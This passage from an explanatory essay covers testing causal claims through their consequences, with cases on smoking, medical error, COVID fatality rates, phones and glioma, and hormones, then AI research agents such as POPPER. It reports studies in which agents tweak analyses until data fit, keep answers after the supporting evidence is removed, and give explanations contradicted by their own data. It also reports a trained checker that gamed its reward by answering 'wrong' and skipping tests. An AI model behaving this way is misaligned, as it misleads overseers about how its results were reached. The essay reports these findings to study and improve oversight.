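In one early study, smokers had 10.73 times the risk. A factor with *u* and *v* both equal to 10.73 would satisfy Cornfield's conditions but could produce a ratio of at most 5.63, so smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91. To explain an observed ratio *r* entirely, *u* and *v* would both need to reach *r* + √(*r*(*r* − 1)), which is known as the E-value. For a ninefold risk, the E-value is 17.5. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) calculates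 an E-value of 6.66 for a ratio of 3.6. *The impossible confounder*, which applies the method to COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that *u* times *v* reach the observed ratio. That requirement is correct but too weak. With a ninefold risk, a factor with *u* and *v* both equal to 3 would meet it, although that factor could produce a ratio of at most 1.8.

X could still exist, although Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had found or even suggested a factor so closely tied to smoking, and Hill thought that such a factor should be easy to detect. The condition also doesn't discredit small ratios, though the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, complains that people have turned it into a rule that only ratios above 3 are credible. More factors could explain a small ratio, but that doesn't mean any of them does. Hill's example was coronary thrombosis, which killed smokers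 at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Diet or lack of exercise could have accounted for a difference of that size, yet he thought there was good evidence that smoking was a cause.

Joseph Berkson suggested that the studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time had started with unrepresentative samples, so that smokers' death rates were higher at first for reasons unrelated to smoking. If so, the two groups' death rates should have converged as the studies went on. The association grew stronger instead, as Zwahlen recounts in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (2009). Zwahlen sees in the 1959 paper an informal use of likelihood ratios, with each objection judged by how well it predicted the data.

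### Is medical error the third leading cause of death?

In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) estimated that errors kill 251,454 hospital patients a year in the United States, which would make medical error the third most common cause of death there. They averaged the rates of death from preventable error in four earlier studies, which ranged from 0.38% to 1.13% of admissions, and multiplied the average, 0.71%, by the 35.4 million hospital admissions in 2013.

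The estimate covers only inpatients, so every death it counts must have happened in hospital. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) puts total hospital deaths at about 700,000 a year, so the claim implies that error causes 36% of them.

A third is possible, so the test needs an independent figure for the share. In several studies, doctors reviewed the records of patients who died in hospital and judged whether each death was preventable. They typically found that 1% to 3% were, and always less than 5%. In the largest recent study, reviewers thought that 3.6% of the deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable. That share of 700,000 deaths is about 25,000 a year, a tenth of the claimed number. Healthy Debate (2019) gives Shojania's own range as 15,000 to 35,000.

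For the claim to be true, the reviewers would have to have missed nine in every ten avoidable deaths. They probably missed some, because few American hospitals do many autopsies, and without one a review of records can easily miss a wrong diagnosis. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that, if caught, might have changed the outcome. But even if all of those deaths were avoidable and the reviewers missed every one, the total number of avoidable deaths would be about 60,000.

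Shojania and Dixon-Woods also explain how the estimate became so large. The studies behind it set out to count cases of harm, and most had no stated method for deciding whether the harm had caused a later death. A patient dying of sepsis may get a rash from an antibiotic that his doctors knew he was allergic to, but the rash doesn't kill him. The studies also counted very few deaths. One found 14 among 2,341 admissions in North Carolina and judged 63% of the harmful events preventable. Makary and Daniel scaled this up to 134,581 deaths, so each of the 14 stands for almost 10,000. Two of the other studies covered only patients on Medicare, the insurance programme mainly for people over 65, but Makary and Daniel applied their rates to all admissions, including the roughly 10% that are for childbirth.

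They also pointed out that an earlier review had reached a similar total, but that review relied mostly on the same studies, so the agreement adds little evidence.

One argument in the reply looks wrong, though the main comparison doesn't depend on it. Shojania and Dixon-Woods say that one of the four sources, from the ratings company HealthGrades, attributed 389,576 deaths a year to preventable harm, more than half of all hospital deaths. Makary and Daniel list that number for the three years 2000–2002, and give HealthGrades' estimate as about 195,000 a year.

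### A fatality rate that needs too many infections

Population figures sometimes provide a hard ceiling, like the café's till. Suppose somebody claims that COVID-19 killed only 0.1% of the people it infected in New York City in the spring of 2020. According to Yang, Kandula and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection-fatality risk of SARS-CoV-2 in New York City*, 21,447 residents died of confirmed or probable COVID-19 between 1 March and 6 June. If they were 0.1% of those infected, the number of infections was

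21,447 / 0.001 = 21.4 million

New York has about 8.5 million residents, so each would have had to catch the virus two or three times in three months.

The death count is the obvious auxiliary assumption to question. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* reports nearly 16,000 deaths by mid-May among people who had tested positive. Counting only those deaths still implies 16 million infections. The claim could be true only if 60% of the 21,447 people had died of something else and every New Yorker had caught the virus.

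The same arithmetic gives the lowest possible rate. If all 8.5 million residents had caught the virus, it would have killed 0.25% of them. The actual rate was higher, because most residents had not been infected. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* estimates that 1.7 million people, or 20% of the city, had been infected by 6 June, and a study of antibodies in patients' blood found the same percentage. That makes the fatality rate about 1.3%. Yang and colleagues, who fitted a model of the epidemic to cases, deaths and people's movements, estimated 1.39%, with a 95% interval from 1.04% to 1.77%.

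All these figures are averages for one city in one season. Yang and colleagues' estimates by age show how much the average conceals:

| Age | Deaths | Share infected | Fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 45 | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| 25–44 | 734 | 22.6% | 0.12% |
| 45–64 | 4,732 | 22.7% | 0.94% |
| 65–74 | 5,181 | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| 75 and over | 10,755 | 12.8% | 14.2% |

A COVID-19 infection fatality rate of 0.1% is about right for New Yorkers between 25 and 44. It could also be right for a country with a much younger population, or for a later year with better treatment. Wilson (2025), in *COVID-19, infection fatality rate (IFR) implied by the serology, antibody, testing*, adjusted the New York data to the population of the whole United States and got 0.86%.

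Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median infection fatality rate of 0.27% across 51 locations, and 0.09% in those with fewer than 118 COVID-19 deaths per million people. New York had about 2,500 deaths per million, so its figures cannot refute a rate of 0.09% in the low-death locations. But deaths per million depend on the fatality rate as well as on how many people caught the virus. Selecting the places with the fewest deaths therefore tends to select those with low fatality rates, along with those that undercounted their deaths.

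### Mobile phones and brain tumours

People can test a claim that something which has spread quickly causes a disease by comparing the claim with the trend in that disease. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified mobile phones as a possible cause of cancer mainly because of two studies of glioma, the most common category of brain cancer. A Swedish study reported large increases in risk. The international Interphone study found an increase only among a small group of the heaviest users.

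Little, Rajaraman and colleagues (2012), in *Mobile phone use and glioma risk*, asked what each study implied for the United States, where the share of people with mobile phones had gone from almost none to almost all. In the simplest version of the calculation, phones multiply the risk by *R* after a delay, and a share *s* of the population has had a phone for at least that long:

expected rate = earlier rate × (1 + s(R − 1))

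The earlier rate, from 1992–1996, was 17.7 gliomas per 100,000 adults a year. If phones multiplied the risk by 1.5 after ten years, the researchers expected 19.5 in 2008, a rise of 10.7%. The formula gives that rise if about 21% of people had a phone ten years earlier. For their main comparison, the researchers used the risks that the two studies reported for different delays and hours of use.

| | Gliomas per 100,000 in 2008 | 95% confidence interval |
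|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the Swedish study | 25.5 | 24.2–27.0 |
| Predicted from Interphone | 16.5 | 15.6–17.5 |
| Predicted from Interphone, ignoring apparent protection | 18.2 | 17.3–19.3 |
| Observed | 17.7 | 16.5–19.0 |

The third row is there because many groups of phone users in Interphone had less glioma than people who did not use phones regularly, probably due to bias in who agreed to take part. The Swedish risks would have produced 44% more tumours than doctors found. The observed rate fits both the Interphone risks and no added risk, so the trend provides almost no evidence for one over the other.

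Population figures are generally poor at detecting an effect in a small exposed group. If phones doubled the risk for one person in twenty and did not affect anyone else, the rate would rise by 5%, to 18.6, which is within the confidence interval for the observed rate. The simple prediction of 19.5 is only just outside that interval, and the prediction's own interval, from 18.5 to 20.7, overlaps it. *Mobile phone use and incidence of glioma in the Nordic countries 1979-2008* (2012), which ran a similar test, rightly concludes only that a flat trend rules out certain magnitudes of risk.

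A delay longer than ten years could also hide an effect, so phones may still carry some risk. But a delay that long would hardly reconcile the Swedish result with the American figures, because the Swedish patients were diagnosed in 1997–2003, soon after phones became common. If phones had raised the risk that quickly in Sweden, the effect should have appeared in America by 2008.

*Changes in diagnosis* can create a trend as well as hide one. Gliomas in the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, increased by 0.73% a year, but gliomas with only a vaguely recorded location fell by 2.35% a year, so doctors had probably become better at identifying where tumours were. If phones were causing the rise in the temporal lobe, it should have accelerated after 1996, but it didn't.

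### Breast cancer after women stopped taking hormones

In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, reported that taking oestrogen and progestin after the menopause raised the risk of breast cancer and heart disease. Many women then stopped taking the hormones, and prescriptions for the two most common products in the United States fell from 61 million in 2001 to 27 million in 2003 and 21 million in 2004. If the hormones caused breast cancer, the number of new cases should have fallen too.

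Ravdin, Cronin and colleagues (2007), in *The Decrease in Breast-Cancer Incidence in 2003 in the United States*, found that the rate of new breast cancer cases fell by 8.6% between 2001 and 2004, after rising by about 0.5% a year in the 1990s. Most of the fall came between mid-2002 and mid-2003.

The size of the fall was about right too. In Patient Care Online, Ravdin gave a rough estimate: if 30% of women over 50 were taking hormones, half of them stopped and stopping halved their risk, the rate should fall by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. His assumptions imply a somewhat larger fall of 11.5%, because if stopping halves the risk, women on hormones had twice the risk of other women and accounted for 46% of the cases. The actual fall was 11.8% among women aged 50 to 69 and 11.1% among older women. But Ravdin chose his numbers after he knew about the fall, so the match is weaker evidence than it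 looks.

The better evidence comes from the groups in which the rate did not clearly fall. Among women under 50, few of whom would have been taking hormones for the menopause, it rose by 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. Among women aged 50 to 69, the rate of tumours with oestrogen receptors, whose growth oestrogen can stimulate, fell by 14.7%, while the rate of tumours without them fell by only 1.7%, which could be chance.

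These comparisons use what epidemiologists call *negative controls*, which are outcomes or groups that the supposed cause should not affect but a rival explanation would. If the cancer registries had begun to miss cases, breast cancer in younger women and other cancers should also have appeared to decline, but neither did. Mammograms did fall by about 3% among women aged 50 to 65, but if that explained the decline, tumours with and without receptors should have declined by similar amounts. Tumours found by mammograms are slightly more likely to have receptors (80%, against 70% of other tumours), but this difference is much too small to explain the gap between the two declines.

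Hill had used the same reasoning, without using the name, about nickel workers in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one death was expected from national rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one was expected. There were 11 deaths from other cancers, against 10 or 11 expected, and 67 from all other causes, against 72. If the men had been generally unhealthy or had been miscounted, deaths from other causes should have been too high as well. The refinery changed its processes in 1923, and men who joined after that had no excess of either cancer. Hill was ready to call this proof of an industrial hazard, although nobody had identified the substance responsible.

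The breast cancer case is slightly less clear. Tumours without oestrogen receptors are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest fall in them. The registries also had no record of receptor status for 15% of patients in 2001 and 8% in 2004, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. Jemal et al. (2007) argued that the drop in hormone use does not explain all of the decline.

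A more basic problem is that these are group-level data. They show that women overall took fewer hormones and had fewer cancers, but not that the women who stopped taking hormones were the ones who avoided cancer. Perhaps women who stopped saw their doctors less, skipped their mammograms and had undetected tumours. Ravdin and colleagues knew of no data showing this, but they could not exclude it. They hoped for an answer from the original trial, where researchers had told the women to stop their pills but encouraged them to keep having mammograms.

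A group's average can move in the opposite direction from the average of every subgroup. Schield describes a magazine whose overall renewal rate rose from January to February although the rate for every kind of subscription fell. About 78% of readers who had renewed before renewed again, compared with 21% of those who had subscribed through agents, so a change in the mix of subscribers was enough to raise the overall rate.

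### How Fisher's tests went wrong

Fisher tested the hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer against two of its consequences, and he thought it failed both times. He reasoned that smokers who inhale should get more lung cancer than those who don't. But in an early hospital survey by Hill and Richard Doll, lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other patients to say that they inhaled. Fisher also argued that smoking had increased more among women than among men in recent decades, so lung cancer should have too, but it had increased more among men.

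The first test relied on patients' descriptions of how they smoked, which are a poor measure of how much smoke reached the relevant part of their lungs over decades. It also assumed that inhaling brings more smoke to the places where tumours start, but a deep breath may carry some of it past those places. The number of cigarettes was a better measure of past exposure. Hill reports that lung cancer killed 0.07 of every 1,000 non-smoking doctors a year, 0.57 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked more. Researchers later asked healthy smokers about inhaling, followed them for years, and found higher death rates among those who inhaled deeply.

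The second test did not account for the *time lag*. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, so the rates of the 1950s reflected the habits of the 1920s, when far more men smoked than women. The following invented figures assume that smoking multiplies the risk by ten, but only after thirty years. If the rate among non-smokers is 1, the rate for the whole population is 1 + 9 × the share of people who smoked thirty years earlier.

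| Year | Men who smoke | Women who smoke | Men's lung cancer rate | Women's lung cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 10% | 0% | – | – |
| 1920 | 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1950 | 60% | 30% | 5.5 | 1.45 |
| 1980 | – | – | 6.4 | 3.7 |

Between 1920 and 1950, smoking rises by 25 percentage points among women and by 10 among men. Over the same years, lung cancer nearly triples among men and rises by less than half among women. Someone who compared the two trends as Fisher did would conclude that smoking does not cause lung cancer, even though it multiplies the risk by ten in this example.

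With the lag included, the sex difference supports the hypothesis Fisher used it to attack, and the Surgeon General's committee counted it as part of the evidence for coherence. The difference also counts against another objection of the time, that lung cancer only seemed to be spreading because doctors had become better at recognizing it. Better diagnosis should have raised the figures for both sexes.

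The lag also implied that women's death rates from lung cancer would catch up once the women who had taken up smoking grew older. Nobody could check this in the 1950s, but from the 1960s onward these rates rose steeply in the United States.

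## AI agents that test claims against data

Fisher had to work out the consequences himself and test them with whatever figures he could find. An AI agent can now work out a consequence, find the data, write the analysis and report a result in minutes. It can also repeat mistakes like Fisher's on a much larger scale. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* warns that agents can keep revising an analysis until the data seem to support a claim, and proposes that they mainly search for ways the claim could fail.

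### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system called POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper. It tests statements such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER starts from the null hypothesis, which is the opposite statement that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. If the null hypothesis is true, other things should be true too, and POPPER tries to show that they aren't.

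1. A design agent (a language model with instructions to plan experiments) proposes a consequence of the null hypothesis. For example, if ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, rare mutations in ZAP70 should not go along with unusual immune traits that depend on interleukin-2. The agent sees the names of the available tables and columns, but none of the data in them.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how strongly the null hypothesis implies the proposed consequence. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose something else.
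3. An execution agent writes and runs code to test the consequence on the data. It reports a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the consequence holds.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user is willing to accept, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the original hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed number of tests.

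Despite its name, POPPER never refutes the hypothesis that the user gives it. If it runs out of tests, the hypothesis is merely unvalidated.

The design agent has to choose each test before seeing the data because choosing afterwards leads to more false positives. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a trial with eleven language models and 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. When a model could try ten analyses on the complete data and see each result, it found a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, depending on the model, instead of the expected 5%. When it had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, it found one in 5.4% to 7.9%.

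### Multiplying e-values

An *e-value* is a non-negative number, calculated from data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the amount a gambler has left after staking one pound on a game that is fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis is true. Ending up with ten pounds or more is evidence against the null hypothesis, because it would happen at most one time in ten if the null hypothesis were true. If it happened more often, those wins alone would bring her average above one pound. For the same reason, POPPER's threshold is 10 when α is 0.1.

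The likelihood ratios in the landlord's table are e-values. If his tenant was at home, the landlord had a 0.6 chance of seeing dark windows, with a ratio of 1.5, and a 0.4 chance of seeing a lighted window, with a ratio of 0.25. The average ratio is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.

To calculate a likelihood ratio, however, POPPER would need to know how probable each result is if the hypothesis is true, and a loosely worded hypothesis about a gene doesn't specify that. It uses a formula that needs only the p-value:

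e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The figures that Huang and colleagues publish for ZAP70 fit κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p).

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70 is more active in tissues where interleukin-2 pathway genes are more active | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
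| 3 | Whether genetic variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Whether rare ZAP70 mutations go along with immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value. The published total of 30.78 implies that POPPER counted this test as 0.5, the same as the worst possible result. The product passed 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER stopped and validated the hypothesis.

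Being able to stop at any point means that a single test has to provide stronger evidence. It needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10, although the user has accepted an error rate of 0.1. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 would also be enough. The tests don't have to be independent, but each e-value must average at most 1 given the results of earlier rounds. If an agent ran the same test twice on the same data and got 0.025 both times, the product would reach 10 even though the second run added no evidence.

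### How often POPPER is right

Huang and colleagues needed hypotheses they knew were false, so they shuffled the columns of their datasets to destroy any relationships between them. For true hypotheses, they used published findings from six fields and the results of laboratory screens for genes that affect interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal. They set α to 0.1. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that POPPER validated.

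| | Published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| False hypotheses validated | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same, without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| The same, with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The last row uses R. A. Fisher's method for combining p-values. The method assumes that the tests are independent and does not account for stopping as soon as the result looks good.

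Nine computational biologists, all with a PhD or working towards one, also tried the interleukin-2 task. Their error rate and power were close to POPPER's, although a study of nine people could easily miss a real difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

Even when the error rate is low, most validated hypotheses can be false if few of those submitted are true. On the interleukin-2 task, validation has a likelihood ratio of 58.0/8.2, or about 7. If half of the submitted hypotheses are true, 88% of the validated ones are true. If only one in ten is true, which is quite possible when a language model generates them in bulk, only 44% of the validated ones are true. Failure to validate a hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 0.46, which lowers a 50% probability that it is true to 31%.

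These figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When the researchers substituted the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The mathematics guarantees a low error rate only if the p-values are valid, and newer models also make mistakes in calculating them. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a cancer genomics task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified outliers in the data, ran a linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery.

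### When the consequence does not follow

The main objection to systems like POPPER is that a language model may derive a consequence that does not follow from the claim, so the agent may correctly run a test that is irrelevant. For POPPER, the dangerous mistake is to test a consequence that could fail even if the null hypothesis were true, because its failure would then count as evidence for the original hypothesis.

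The second ZAP70 test seems to make this mistake. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells, a type of white blood cell, and T cells also produce most interleukin-2. A tissue with many T cells will therefore show more activity in both genes, whether or not one regulates the other. The number of T cells is a confounder, like the gene Fisher proposed for smoking. ZAP70 does regulate interleukin-2, so POPPER's verdict was correct, but without the second test the product after four rounds would have been only 5.8.

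The relevance checker is supposed to catch such tests. It clearly helps, since false validations in the two immune tasks rose from about 8% to at least 30% when the researchers removed it. But it is somewhat lenient. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests by the same criteria, and judged 77% of the consequences to be strongly implied, compared with the checker's 85%. The researchers also had another model classify the causes of 128 failed runs, and it found a test that did not follow from the hypothesis in 17.2% of them. (Misread p-values were the most common problem, at 35.9%.)

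The measured error rates probably understate this problem. Shuffling the columns of a table removes every correlation between them, including those due to a confounder. In the shuffled data, ZAP70 would no longer correlate with interleukin-2 genes, so the second test would correctly find nothing. In real data about a gene that is active in T cells but has no effect on interleukin-2, the same test could easily find a correlation.

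A negative control would be a better safeguard than a second model's opinion. The agent could repeat its test on several other genes that are active in T cells but known not to affect interleukin-2. If they show the same correlation, the test can't distinguish a true hypothesis from a false one. Huang and colleagues report that POPPER often includes negative controls, but the procedure doesn't require them.

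### Testing an explanation under new conditions

An agent can also get a correct result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of photons reveal which of two particles, a muon or an electron, passed the detector and produced the light. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one, which is higher for muons. The spread of the arrival times is less reliable, because it separates the two particles at distances of 20 and 25 metres but hardly at all at 10.

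In 7 of 28 runs, the agent's result held up under the conditions it had presented as evidence, but its own data contradicted its explanation. This happened in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

Eulig proposes a *regime-shift check* to catch such cases. The checker uses the agent's explanation to make a signed prediction, which states which of two quantities will be larger, for conditions that the agent did not use to support the explanation. The checker then looks up the result for those conditions or runs the simulator once more. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the explanation before anyone relies on it.

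In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that an electron sets off a shower of particles, so its light should be more spread out than a muon's at every distance. This is what its own simulations showed:

| Distance | Spread for electrons | Spread for muons | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.68 ns | 4.73 ns | Yes |
| 20 m | 9.10 ns | 10.25 ns | No |
| 25 m | 6.61 ns | 8.84 ns | No |

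Agents can be more careful with other people's claims than with their own. In one Claude run, the instructions falsely stated that electrons have a larger share of early photons. The agent checked the data and rejected the claim. It recommended using the spread of arrival times instead, explaining that a muon's long track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own figure for the muon spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

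A reviewer who read only the explanation could easily have accepted it. Muons do leave long tracks, and it sounds reasonable that a long track would spread out the light. The mistake is visible only by comparing the 10 to 15 nanoseconds with the 6.73 in the table. A second model that criticizes the argument without the data has the same difficulty, as does a model that answers follow-up questions from memory.

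Three other Claude agents made a mistake that this check did not catch. They measured early light as the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each flash's own duration. At close range, electrons produced about eight times as many photons as muons, and a few late photons made the flash last longer, so most of the light fell within that window. The agents concluded that electrons produce more early light than muons. Eulig used the same data to recalculate the share within one nanosecond of the first photon, and got 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. But this requires knowing the right measure, and a scientist working on a new problem may not know it.

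The two checks together caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after finding those cases, all in a single simulator. The checks can also raise false alarms. In another run, Gemini claimed that muons have the larger spread, and its results supported this at 10 and 20 metres but not at 25. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres too, so the reversal was a fluctuation. Each run had only 50 particles of each kind, so a checker should work out how much the result varies by chance before treating a wrong sign as a refutation.

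### How well models look for refutations

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. People tended to guess something like "even numbers increasing by two" and to try sets such as 8, 10, 12. These sets fitted, so people became more confident in their guess. But the rule was "any three increasing numbers". Since 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, a yes is equally likely under either, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. Somebody who tries 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, also gets a yes and learns that the guess is too narrow.

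Trying 8, 10, 12 is a *positive test*, because it fits the guess, and trying 1, 2, 3 is a *negative test*. Negative tests aren't always better. If the guess were "any increasing numbers" and the rule were "even numbers increasing by two", then 1, 2, 3 would be a positive test, and the answer "no" would refute the guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turned Wason's task into a word game for language models. A model might see three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". If it guesses "vertebrates" and then proposes only fish and birds, it will never find out that insects count too. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

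The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Models without extended reasoning succeeded in 33% to 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive. The smallest reasoning models did worse, with GPT-5-Nano succeeding in 12% of games. Across all games, the chance of success was much lower when a higher share of the tests were positive. This is partly because the researchers chose the examples so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. Models also failed for other reasons. GPT-5.2-Chat had tried at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, in 92% of the games it lost.

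Agents that do longer research tasks often don't use the evidence they collect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs they analysed, made a claim without testing it in 53%, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. A language model labelled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes making agents record each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief, which would at least let an overseer see where an agent stopped using the evidence.

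*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a direct test of whether an agent's answer depends on the data. The researchers removed or reversed the evidence for the correct answer and ran the agents again. The agents often noticed that the evidence was gone but gave the same answer, and the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. An overseer who asks such an agent to check a claim against data may think the answer comes from an external test when it comes from the model's prior beliefs.

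Computer programs provide a cleaner measure of how well models refute claims, because one valid input that produces the wrong output proves a program wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, February 2025) gave models 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests and asked for such inputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found them for fewer than 9% of the programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself.

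Models have become much better at this since then. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 broke 76% of the wrong programs in its tests, and the best model broke 82%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the programs are different. But in one part of the test, the best model still broke 77% of 1,046 programs that had passed all the standard tests before a person found a fault.

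Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model to find faults in programs. They first rewarded it for saying correctly whether a program was wrong. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by usually answering "wrong", and it nearly stopped running tests. They then gave 5% of the total reward for a correct "wrong" verdict and 75% for an input that broke the program. With the new rewards, training raised the model's success rate from 41% to 63%.

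### Comparing causes in a claim and its evidence

For many claims, the only available evidence is text. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) describes a system that extracts cause-and-effect relations from a claim and from the evidence and compares them. The system distinguishes four relations: one event can cause, prevent or enable another, or be intended to cause it. It then uses four rules to determine the verdict.

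| Rule | What the system looks for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The same relation between similar or causally linked events | Supported |
| Misalignment | Opposite relations, such as "causes" and "prevents", between similar events | Refuted |
| Causal loop | A chain in the evidence that leads from the claim's cause to its effect | Supported |
| Cherry-picking | Two pieces of evidence that link the same cause to different or opposite effects | Conflicting evidence |

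For example, suppose the claim is that poor infrastructure causes economic decline. If the evidence links poor infrastructure to inefficient transport, inefficient transport to supply disruptions, and supply disruptions to economic decline, the causal loop rule supports the claim.

The system's main advantage is that an overseer can read these steps and see where one is wrong, but its accuracy is poor. It had an F1 score of 0.50 on 86 pairs of claims and evidence that the researchers selected because a rule applied. (F1 combines the share of a system's verdicts that are correct with the share of correct verdicts that it finds, and 1 is perfect.) GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.67, although its training data may have included some of the claims. The system failed on double negatives, and it could not use evidence about non-ionizing radiation to check a claim about 5G because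 it had no information that 5G is a kind of non-ionizing radiation.

The rules also ignore the conditions under which each relation holds, a weakness that better language processing would not fix. Rebboud and colleagues illustrate misalignment with the claim that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue over time and evidence that daily low-intensity exercise prevents chronic fatigue. Their rule treats the two statements as contradictory, but both can be true, because hard exercise may cause fatigue while gentle exercise prevents it.

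Evidence that doesn't settle a claim outright is harder for models to use. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, divided 1,500 pairs of claims and evidence into two types. In deductive cases, the verdict follows directly from the evidence. In abductive cases, the reader has to choose the most plausible explanation of incomplete evidence. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, all now old models, had these average error rates:

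| Claims | Deductive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% | 32% |
| Climate | 16% | 49% |
| Rumours on social media | 20% | 45% |

Only 167 of the pairs were abductive, and some of the answers marked correct are debatable. In one pair, the claim is that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, and the evidence is about seasons on Neptune. In the answer key, the evidence supports the claim because Pluto and Neptune are near each other. A cautious reader would call the evidence insufficient, but the models had to choose between "supports" and "refutes". The difficulty still matters for consequence tests, because when a predicted consequence turns out to be true, the overseer has to judge whether the claim or something else explains it best.

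Models also tend to treat a lack of support as a refutation. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 claims about interactions between proteins. Its verdicts matched the expert databases on 60% of the claims when it was given one abstract that experts had used as a reference, but on only 52% when it was given five abstracts from an automatic search. In both conditions it called too many claims false when it had found no support for them. Finding no support in five abstracts is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

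Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could keep searching, agreed with the databases on about three quarters of these claims. But repeated searching didn't always help, and OpenScholar agreed on fewer than half. On 85 claims about excited states of atomic nuclei, Claude Code and Codex declined to answer more than half the time. Ai and colleagues' own agent keeps a separate record of each fact it finds and whether that fact supports the claim. It declined 36% of the time and agreed with the database on 52% of the claims, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 19% for Codex.

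## How a model checks its own answers

Many claims can't be tested against outside data, so an overseer can only compare a model's answer with its other answers. Methods differ in how much they use the claim's consequences. The simplest is just to repeat the question, and the most demanding is to assume the answer is true and work out what else would follow. The original experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date, but later studies have shown where the methods fail.

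### Repeating the question

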